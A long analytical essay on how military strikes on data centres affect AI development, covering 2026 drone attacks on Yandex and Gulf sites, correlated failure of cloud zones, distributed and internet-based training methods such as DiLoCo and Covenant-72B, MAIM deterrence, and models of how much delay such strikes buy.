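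On 16 October, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia could not easily replace the A100s. Ten days later, Yandex said all three computers had escaped damage and that it was moving them to new sites. It plans to house them separately and keep training language models on them, according to Российская газета's *Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and it has not said when the machines will run again.

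If Yandex is right, an attack can stop a data centre without destroying its most valuable machines. In the formula for average survivors, k is the chance that an attack destroys a site it finds, but a data centre needs one value of k for halting work and another for wrecking the chips. The chance of halting work for days or weeks seems high, since a fire stopped Sasovo completely. The chance of wrecking the chips is lower and depends on where the drones, fire and water reach.

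These machines are small enough to move. Together they score about 50 petaflops on Linpack, the Top500's test, which implies very roughly 2,600 to 4,000 A100s, or around 1,000 H100-equivalents. A few megawatts are enough to run them. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has more than a thousand times as much computing performance. After an attack, the owner of Colossus 2 could truck the chips away but would have to find another site with enough power for them.

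After an attack, a developer short of machines would have to switch servers between training and inference. Yandex already does this every day with some of its servers, which answer users' requests during the day and train models at night, when traffic falls to about a tenth of its peak.

### Why neighbouring zones failed together

Availability zones (AZs) protect well against accidents because a fire or flood in one is unlikely to reach another, but an attacker can choose to hit several. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

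Part of the problem is spare capacity. If three equal zones each run at 60 per cent of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 per cent. If two fail, the last would need to run at 180 per cent. Yandex came close to this on 11 October, when two of its cloud zones were down and new virtual machines could run only in two others. It stopped granting customers extra capacity, according to electrikman.ru's *Сбой Yandex Cloud 11 октября 2026 года* (2026), which relayed the company's status log.

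Many databases keep one copy of their records in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies agree, which keeps the copies consistent. If two zones fail, the database may also be unable to record anything new, even if the third zone still holds a complete copy.

Zones can also share a weak point that nobody has noticed. On 30 March 2025, one Yandex data centre lost both of its supposedly independent power lines after an accident at the substation that fed both, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА атаковали ЦОД «Яндекса»* (2026). It was the first time in the data centre's 15 years that both lines had failed at once.

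War adds a larger common cause, the opponent's decision to attack data centres at all. Ukrainian drones had never hit one in Russia before 8 October, and by 16 October they had hit at least four. The formula for average survivors starts with an attack already under way, but a company deciding where to keep its copies has to allow for the chance that one happens. Let c be the chance that an opponent attacks the sites in a region, and fk the chance that it then finds and destroys any given site. If the region has n sites, then:

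average survivors = n(1 − cfk)

chance of losing all n sites = c(fk)ⁿ

If the sites failed independently, the second figure would be (cfk)ⁿ, which is much smaller. Suppose that c is one in eight and fk is 0.8, so that each site has a 10 per cent chance of being lost. With three sites, the chance of losing them all would be one in 1,000 if they failed independently, but the corrected chance is 6.4 per cent, or about one in 16. As in the earlier example of the stolen list of addresses, the average number of survivors is the same either way, here 2.7.

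Adding three more sites in the same region would lower the chance of total loss only to 3.3 per cent. Putting them in a second region with an equal but independent risk would lower it to 0.4 per cent. But distance alone doesn't make the risks independent. The three Yandex sites are more than 200 kilometres apart, and Ukraine hit all of them in four nights. Iran struck in the UAE and Bahrain on the same day.

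MiroHost's reserve capacity was safer because it was in three NATO countries that Russia was not attacking. Copies of AI models in a neutral or allied country would have the same advantage, but Brookings warns that sites abroad fall under local law and face their own risks of theft and sabotage. In a war between major powers, an ally's sites might also become targets.

### How far the evidence applies to AI sites

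We can learn more from the attacks about inference than about training. To move to another region, a cloud customer needs only a copy of its software and data and enough suitable servers, and a trained model needs the same things to run elsewhere. No attack hit a frontier training campus. Kaluga's 63 megawatts is about one twentieth of the power Colossus 2 has for computing.

Large AI sites have the same weak points. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. A bigger campus has more of this equipment, so a few drones might stop only part of it, as they did at Kaluga. The Gulf and Russian sites were also within easy reach of their attackers, and sending a drone to Tennessee would be much harder.

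Operators have begun to copy some of the methods that protect mobile missiles. Yandex has opened a new cloud zone at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, and is spreading its computing over more regions of Russia. CNews cites a blog's claim that the company also hid its data centres on maps after the first strike. Russia's digital ministry has recommended nets, signal jammers, camouflage and underground construction. An investment director quoted by TechRadar estimates that protective measures add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a site. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Camouflage might help a site of a few megawatts but would do little for the largest training sites because they are so conspicuous.

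## Whether training can be spread out as well

Camouflage does little to protect a gigawatt campus, but a developer might be able to train without such a campus. If it could divide a frontier training run among many sites, an attack on one would stop only part of the work. A company can link its own large data centres with private fibre-optic cable, or many owners of small machines can train one model together over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse these approaches, although one company controls the linked data centres and a volunteer network may have nobody in control.

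### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Companies have a reason to link sites even in peacetime, because it may be hard to get enough electricity at one site. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. Epoch therefore worked out how a company might divide a 10-gigawatt run among 23 sites.

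They chose gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, that each have between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates 2 per cent of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks. A data centre would be built near each plant, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the data centres. The owners of these plants might not agree, so the list is only a rough guide to where power is available.

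Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million GB200 chips. At 30 per cent of their rated speed, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. That is a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI published the design. The imagined model has 72 trillion weights, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The sites would share the run through data parallelism, so each would hold a full copy of the model and exchange gradients with the others once per step. The design works only if this exchange is short compared with the computing:

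1. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI estimates this limit at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps.
2. A run of 100 days has 8.64 million seconds, or 4.8 seconds for each step.
3. The researchers allow the exchange 5 per cent of that, about a quarter of a second. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, the run would take 105 days instead of 100.
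4. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometres of fibre.
5. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of 72 trillion weights is about 1.15 petabits. A line that carries 6 petabits a second needs 192 milliseconds to send it.

The delay and the transfer together take about 220 milliseconds, just under the limit. The sites would form a ring and pass partial sums both ways around it, so each link would carry as much data as the full gradient in each direction.

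Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the fibre would still be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Digging the trenches costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the cable about $6,700, for a total of roughly $290 million. Switches add $120 million, bringing the whole network to $410 million. That is less than half of 1 per cent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI allows for constructing the data centres, and the computers would cost another $150 billion.

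The batch size is the least certain number in the calculation. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, had 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step of the 10-gigawatt run would last only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. But Epoch AI bases its estimate on evidence that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text, and DeepSeek v3 trained on only 14.8 trillion tokens. Scaling its batch up by the same rule gives about 730 million tokens and a step of 3.2 seconds. The exchange would then take about 7 per cent as long as the computing, and the design would still work.

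Companies still prefer single campuses because links can fail and interstate permits are slow to arrange. Epoch AI expects them to build sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to link sites of hundreds of megawatts or more when they want over 10 gigawatts in total.

### Linked data centres in practice

The best-documented linked runs cover much shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but since Llama 4 has run single training jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. The buildings share the work through data parallelism, as in Epoch AI's design, and the ways of dividing a model that need more communication are used only within each building. Only 11.3 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings.

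The links between the buildings have only about a third to an eighth of the capacity they would need if every chip used them at full speed. Meta can tolerate this because each layer's gradient is sent as soon as it is ready, while the chips are still calculating the gradients of other layers. The slowest 1 per cent of messages take at least 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 microseconds inside one. Delays that short imply distances of about ten kilometres, whereas many of Epoch AI's sites are hundreds of kilometres apart.

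To study longer distances, Li and colleagues connected small groups of chips through spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre, and simulated runs on 100,000 chips. In one simulation, they raised the delay on each link from 50 microseconds to a millisecond, which is about what 200 kilometres of fibre adds. Each training step then took 7 per cent longer on a network that lost no data. Real long-distance links lose some data, which the chips have to resend. Between Meta's regions, the loss rate is more than 20 times the rate inside a building. When the simulated network lost 0.02 per cent of its packets, the same increase in delay made each step 30 per cent longer, or 93 per cent longer if the buildings divided the model by layers instead.

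Those slowdowns exceed Epoch AI's 5 per cent allowance. Epoch AI's calculation leaves out lost packets and assumes one large transfer at the end of each step, whereas Meta's chips send many smaller messages, each of which incurs the delay. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by sending some data twice or by exchanging larger pieces less often. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem harder because the sites must exchange gradients for all the experts, including those that a given token doesn't use. Sites training Epoch AI's hypothetical model, for instance, would exchange gradients for 18 times as many weights as the model uses per token. In tests with 128 experts and very little capacity between the clusters, Meta's chips trained 49 per cent faster when the clusters divided the model by layers. The best way to divide the work therefore depends on the model as well as the distance.

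Other companies disclose less. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI. Kryś and colleagues say that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, but that it has not published the distances between them. Microsoft plans to train models across a network of large AI data centres in different regions, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

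Linking the sites doesn't hide them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute regulation, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even when they combine several locations. Each site would be too big to keep secret, and the laying of cables between them would be easy to track.

That argument weakens for smaller runs. A 1-gigawatt run, somewhat below the current capacity of Colossus 2, would need only about 43 megawatts at each of 23 sites, and Epoch AI's satellite searches are most likely to miss sites under 100 megawatts. At Epoch AI's prices, the trenches would cost about $250 million, or nearly 3 per cent of the $9 billion for the buildings, which a large company could afford. It might not have to dig many of them, since Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has vast amounts of unused fibre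 in the ground. But the company would still have to buy about 370,000 chips, and an opponent could trace the chips instead of looking for a single campus.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

The ordinary internet is far too slow for the method that Epoch AI and Meta describe. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sites exchanging full gradients after every batch would take about eight days per step to train DeepSeek v3, and some 5,000 years for the whole run.

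Most attempts to train over the internet rely on a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each node, meaning one self-contained group of machines, trains alone for many steps before it contacts the others. One round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
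2. Each node trains its copy in the ordinary way for, say, 100 steps without contacting anyone. The copies gradually become different.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is a list with one number for every weight, which records how far that weight has moved.
4. The nodes exchange these lists and average them.
5. Each node goes back to its starting weights and applies the averaged movement. It also adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.
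6. All the nodes now hold identical weights again, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 2.00 and, after 100 steps, is 2.10 on one node and 2.04 on another. The average change is 0.07, so both nodes restart from 2.07, plus any adjustment carried over from earlier rounds.

The nodes exchange one list per 100 steps instead of 100 gradients, and they can also compress the list. When the start-up Covenant AI trained its model Covenant-72B over the internet, each node sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The node kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round, so it eventually sent small changes that continued in the same direction.

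The table applies these savings to the made-up model with 100 billion weights and 2.5 million training steps. It counts only the time one node would need to send its own updates over a 1 gigabit per second line.

| Method | Exchanges | Sending time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient after every step | 2.5 million | 127 years |
| Full list after every 100 steps | 25,000 | 15 months |
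| Compressed list after every 100 steps | 25,000 | 6 days |

These savings have a cost in efficiency. While the nodes work alone, their copies drift apart, and an average of several different copies is a less useful correction than a gradient that all the nodes calculated from the same weights. The loss grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then:

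extra compute needed = 1.5 raised to the power log₈(number of nodes)

By this formula, training takes 2.25 times as much compute on 64 nodes and about 6 times as much on 10,000. A developer could make up the difference with more chips or a longer run, but with the same total number of chips, a run that takes three months in one place would take a year and a half on 10,000 nodes. The formula extrapolates far from a single comparison, and there is evidence that the efficiency loss shrinks as models grow. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that their version came closer to ordinary training as they increased the model's size and the amount of text.

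Memory is another limit. In DiLoCo, every node holds a complete copy of the model. Training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.2 terabytes, which just fits on a server with eight B200 chips. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, or about 30 such servers at each node. Some developers avoid this by giving each node only part of the model. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the results that pass between nodes by up to 100 times. But at least one copy of every part must survive for such a run to continue, so each part needs spare nodes.

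### Training that continues when a site fails

In the original DiLoCo, all the nodes must finish their steps before any of them can start the next round, so one broken node holds up the rest. Douillard and Rush's team at Google removed this dependence. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, averages them, and sends back the result. It leaves out any group that has failed until that group returns. The program also divides the model into 24 pieces and updates one piece per step, which keeps the network traffic even.

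The team tested the method with simulated breakdowns. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year on average, one fails about every 26 seconds. At that rate, conventional training spent only 58 per cent of its time on useful work, even with software that carries on without the broken chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88 per cent. A model of 5 billion parameters trained with the method under simulated breakdowns averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for one trained conventionally without breakdowns.

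The breakdowns in these simulations were random and temporary. An attack might knock out whole sites permanently, but the same mechanism should let the remaining sites continue, since each group has a full copy of the model. The central program would be an obvious target, but it runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so an operator could keep a spare elsewhere.

In one small test of long-distance training, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can supply. The model is 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, but the links are more than a million times slower, so the training used at least 200 times less bandwidth per parameter. The data-centre newsletter Data Center Richness expects the method to supplement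 giant clusters with scattered chips rather than replace them, because the largest models still need fast connections inside each group of chips.

### The largest runs over the internet

Independent groups have gone further than Google in using small nodes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with a suitable server could join. Each node had at least eight B200 chips. At most 20 nodes contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point. The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time. Twenty such servers draw roughly 300 kilowatts, about as much as 270 American homes.

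Contributors joined without being checked in advance. A program tested whether their updates improved the model's predictions on small samples of text, and a blockchain tracked the participants and their rewards. When a node left, another usually took its place, because slightly more nodes were active than each round could use.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier internet runs and with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023. The compute figures are based on the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all four models with the same software. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores about 25 per cent.

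| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a large improvement on the earlier internet runs. It matched Llama 2 on some tests with about half as much training text, but scored lower on others. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending to a passage, it scored 80.6 per cent against Llama 2's 84.3. Different training data probably explains part of both results. Even so, Covenant-72B is a 2026 model, and Llama 2 was already three years old.

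The gap in compute is larger. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, so the newest models may be several thousand times ahead. The compute of training runs over the internet has grown faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up around mid-2031.

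Training runs over the internet may run out of machines before they reach a technical limit. Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about what GPT-4 needed. The world's Bitcoin miners own equipment worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would have been a frontier run at the end of 2025, but nobody has gathered dispersed hardware on anything close to that scale for training. Epoch AI considers much larger internet runs technically feasible but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds much larger runs on small nodes feasible, at falling efficiency, but its model extrapolates well beyond any run yet completed.

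Unlike volunteers, a government could order the owners of server rooms to take part and could pay for fast lines between the rooms. It would have less reason to accept the losses from spreading out training while its large sites still worked, so the method would appeal most to a country that had already lost those sites or expected to.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

All of these were pretraining runs, and pretraining needs the most communication. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at its tasks are ordinary inference, so thousands of scattered copies can produce them without communicating with each other. A separate group of machines, the trainers, adjusts the weights. A 20,000-token attempt takes up well under a megabyte, compared with 200 gigabytes for the gradient of the made-up model.

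The copies do need new weights from time to time. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, developers reduce the waiting by letting the copies work with weights that are often two to five updates old while the next version is on its way. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes produced attempts that were used to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights.

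Inference accounts for so much of the work partly because it is slow. Generating an attempt can take more chip-hours than the training calculation that follows, even if it uses fewer FLOP. Prime Intellect increased inference's share further by discarding groups of attempts that the model could not learn from, for instance because they had all scored the same.

Suppose that four fifths of the compute for reinforcement learning is inference, as in INTELLECT-2. If reinforcement learning took half of the compute for a new model, scattered machines could do 40 per cent of the total work. If it took 90 per cent, they could do 72 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent would be pretraining and weight adjustment, which a much smaller site could handle in the same time. Generating artificial training text is also inference, so it would raise the scattered share further.

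Model size limits how far training can be spread out. Sending each new version of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about nine minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3's files take three and a half hours at that speed, so copies of K3 on ordinary lines would fall many versions behind. Large models would need server rooms with connections of 10 gigabits per second or more.

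INTELLECT-2 was also not a clear success. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although they could not tell whether distributed training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the new forms of reinforcement learning are something "we don't understand as well" as pretraining. A future method might need much more communication.

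Even so, reinforcement learning could matter most after an attack. Server rooms that survived to run a finished model could also generate the attempts at tasks needed to train it further, as long as a modest group of training machines survived somewhere. The country could then keep improving its existing model, perhaps for specific military or industrial tasks, but it would still struggle to pretrain a larger one.

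### What an attacker would have to find

Spreading training across linked data centres gives an attacker more targets but doesn't hide them. An attacker could find the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design about as easily as a single campus. If each attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, the chance of losing all 23 sites is about 9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the single campus.

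An attacker with too few weapons to hit every site would do less damage. Suppose it destroys ten of the 23 equal-sized sites on day 70 of a 100-day run. The other 13 already have the latest weights, so they could redivide the batches among themselves and finish the remaining 30 days of work in about 53 days. The cables are another weak point. The sites could route around one cut in the ring, but two cuts would split them into two groups that could no longer average their gradients with each other at every step. The groups could then switch to DiLoCo over slower lines, with some loss of efficiency.

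Only much smaller nodes could be hidden the way missile trucks are. An attacker would have trouble telling them from ordinary server rooms, so most would probably survive. They would still share some weak points. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged every update through one company's online storage service, and a wide internet failure would have stopped the exchange. Each node also held the complete weights, so an opponent could join a network that is open to anyone and receive the model as it improved. A government that wanted secrecy would have to control and guard its own nodes.

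Covenant-72B shows that this kind of training works at about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, and INTELLECT-2 shows that the inference part of reinforcement learning can spread across hundreds of nodes. Frontier pretraining still needs large sites, which an attacker can find. If small nodes could do that work too, the attacker would have to search for training machines as it already must for inference machines, and the difference between training and inference that suggested the comparison to silos and submarines would largely disappear.

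## How long destroying compute would delay AI development

An attacker that destroys a rival's large training sites gains only time, because the rival can rebuild. How much time the attacker needs depends on how far behind it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries whose developers are six months apart, and assumes that the follower gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates from data, but they suggest that a strike might have to halt a leader for longer than its lead before the attacker draws level. The attacker would also have to keep its own sites working in the meantime.

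### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that sabotage is easy enough for this threat to exist already. They called this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They most fear a bid for superintelligence, which *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain.

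The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres or power plants as a last resort. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a further stage of wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Wildeford and Delaney replied to the proposal in detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They wrote that AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and that a rival may not be able to see how far a project has got. A government might also hesitate to carry out its threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The most relevant objection here is that an attack might not work for long, because a developer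 could rebuild its data centres, move a training run elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

Hendrycks answered the point about red lines with an example that MIRI quotes, saying that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would cross the line. He expected such an effort to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. A commenter on the article accepted that poor visibility and uncertain results make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but argued that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of compute. States that value this stability could agree to keep their compute concentrated, or threaten to attack anyone who built a large data centre underground.

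In 2026 Iran publicly threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), but never carried out the threat.

### A model of strikes on compute

Neither side of this exchange had an estimate of how much time an attack would buy. A quantitative model published in 2026, with a longer paper on its method, supplies one. Its author, whom Delaney mentored during the project, proceeded in four steps:

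1. Choose a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or superintelligence, and the effective compute needed to train it. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for the same performance, the same chips count double. The milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
2. Project how much compute the United States and China will have, and how they will divide it among sites. Global growth follows a forecast by Romeo Dean, and the division follows Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, because the author expects the United States to restrict imports, smuggling and remote access.
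3. Project algorithmic progress with the AI Futures Project's model, in which more compute leads to faster improvement.
4. Remove the compute that an attack destroys, run the projection again, and measure how much later the country reaches the milestone.

The author then compared three levels of attack.

| Attack | Targets | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres, with 50 to 90 per cent of national compute, or the plants that make and package advanced chips | Very little delay from the data centres alone. The chip plants alone cause nearly ten times as much at the peak, but only if the attack comes early |
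| Medium | Data centres and chip plants together | A peak not much higher, but the attack stays effective until later in development |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 per cent of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

The author estimates an overall delay of one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every scenario. If these estimates are right, an attacker can postpone superintelligence but can't stop a country that keeps racing from eventually reaching it.

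Even the shorter delays would require a large operation. One conservative estimate is several dozen targets among data centres and chip plants, each of which may contain several halls or grid connections that the attacker has to hit separately. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, and its forces are less able to strike across an ocean. Attacking the chip plants would also damage China's own supply, since Chinese developers depend heavily on Nvidia chips made there.

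The model expresses damage as a share of national compute, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could destroy that share. Its projections assume the attack succeeds, so an attacker should expect a shorter delay.

### Why a single wave of strikes buys little time

A simpler calculation shows why attacks on data centres alone achieve so little. Suppose that a country's AI compute triples every year, roughly the recent world rate, and call the amount on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack, the country has 3ᵗ after t years. If an attack destroys 90 per cent of the installed compute but new chips keep arriving on schedule, it has:

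compute after t years = 3ᵗ − 0.9

The country regains its old level of compute in about seven months. The table shows the delay for a project that needs three times that level, which the country would otherwise have reached after a year.

| Attack | Compute after one year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | none |
| 90% of installed compute destroyed | 2.1 | 3 months |
| 90% of chip supply stopped | 1.2 | 21 months |
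| Both | 0.3 | 25 months |
| Both, and 90% of the remaining new chips destroyed | 0.12 | 50 months |

When compute triples each year, two thirds of the chips in use at the end of a year were added during that year. An attacker that wants a long delay therefore has to stop new chips from arriving. But attacking only the chip plants does not delay a project that can finish with the compute already installed. This is why, in the strike model, such attacks become less effective as development advances, and why an attacker that waits for proof of a dangerous project may have only data centres left as useful targets.

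These are delays in obtaining chips, and better methods would shorten the resulting delay in AI development. The calculation also assumes that the defender would not reassign surviving chips to new owners or uses, but a government in this position probably would.

### Giving one developer the surviving chips

In the strike model, the defending government can respond by taking over compute. The leading developer then receives 90 per cent of both the surviving compute and any compute built afterwards, and devotes all of it to research and development. Before the takeover, customer inference used an assumed 37 per cent of that developer's compute.

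If the government pools the country's chips in the same month as a medium attack, it nearly cancels the delay. After an attack on the chip plants alone, pooling can leave the leading developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten Washington into pooling American chips.

The Epoch AI estimates given earlier show where the compute comes from. At the end of 2025, the United States had perhaps 72 per cent of the world's working total, or about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI used about 1.7 million. With 37 per cent on customers, OpenAI had about 1.1 million for research and development. Suppose that an attack destroys 90 per cent of American compute, spread evenly among its owners:

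| Response | H100-equivalents on OpenAI's development | Share of the level before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps serving customers as before | 110,000 | 10% |
| OpenAI turns its own inference chips to development | 170,000 | 16% |
| The government gives it 90% of all surviving chips | 1,040,000 | 94% |

The leading company could recover a little development compute by switching over its own inference chips, but most of the recovery would come from chips the government took from other owners. The amount recovered therefore depends on how much of the country's compute the company already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of the world's data-centre AI chips that one AI company could own at 10 to 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, the takeover would restore slightly more development compute than the company had before. At 40 per cent, it would restore only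 about a quarter of the original amount, because few chips would be left for the government to take.

A takeover on this scale would shut down most other AI services in the country, including some that its armed forces and industry rely on. Russia's wartime order to private data centres covered only 10 per cent of their capacity. A government that feared losing the whole contest might go much further, but it would first need legal authority, engineers and a way to move work between companies that use different chips and software.

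### Which inference machines can help develop a new model

The takeover works only if chips that served customers can also do research. Most of the newest data-centre chips can, since Nvidia sells the same H100s and GB300s for both purposes. Gan's model assumes that serving customers, capability research and safety research all share one pool of chips. Yandex already switches servers to training every night.

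Inference servers can most easily take on more inference, such as attempting reinforcement-learning tasks or writing synthetic training text. They can also run copies of the model as research assistants that write code and analyse results. Small experiments are nearly as easy, because a single eight-chip server can train a model with tens of billions of parameters. Fine-tuning a very large model is harder. Kimi K3 can run on one server with eight B300s, but fine-tuning it would take about 20 such servers joined by fast links.

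These machines are least suited to frontier pretraining. If 170,000 H100-equivalents survived at one site and achieved 30 per cent of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in nearly four months. By the efficiency formula given earlier, the run would take about six months if the same chips were split among ten sites and trained with DiLoCo. It would take over a year if they were split among 2,000 server rooms, with far more machines and lines to keep working.

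Some hardware would contribute much less:

- Chips designed only for inference may lack the software, memory or number formats that training requires.
- Gaming cards hold too little memory for anything but small models, and they sit in homes behind slow connections.
- Servers bought to run separate copies of a model may have no fast network between them, even in the same building.
- Older chips still work, but a site with a fixed power supply gets much less computing from them.

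A thousand scattered servers can therefore do valuable research even though they work poorly as a training cluster. Using them for AI development also leaves less computing time for the country's other needs. The 170,000 chips in the earlier example could not support millions of agents while also repeating Grok 4's training run at full speed.

### Whether chips, sites and money would keep arriving

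Chip plants are the most damaging target because they take so long to replace. Building one typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer facing both kinds of attack in the earlier table would reach its goal after about three years, so rebuilt plants would help it little. The 50-month delay in the last row is less certain, because some plants could be running again by then unless the attacker hit them too.

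An attack on those plants would also mean a wider war. In the strike model, destroying only TSMC and SMIC, the leading chipmakers in Taiwan and China, would choke the whole supply. But TSMC makes chips for most of the world, so the attacker would lose its own access, and Taiwan and its allies would have their own reasons to respond.

Chips also need buildings and electricity. By Epoch AI's estimates, about 4 million H100-equivalents had left the factories by the end of 2025 but were not yet working. Such a reserve would survive strikes on data centres, but it would be useless without power. A grid connection can take years, though developers can avoid part of the wait by using their own gas turbines. Sites already under construction would be the quickest replacements, but the attacker could also find them in satellite images. The simple calculation ignores this bottleneck, so three months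 is probably too short an estimate of the delay from a single wave of strikes.

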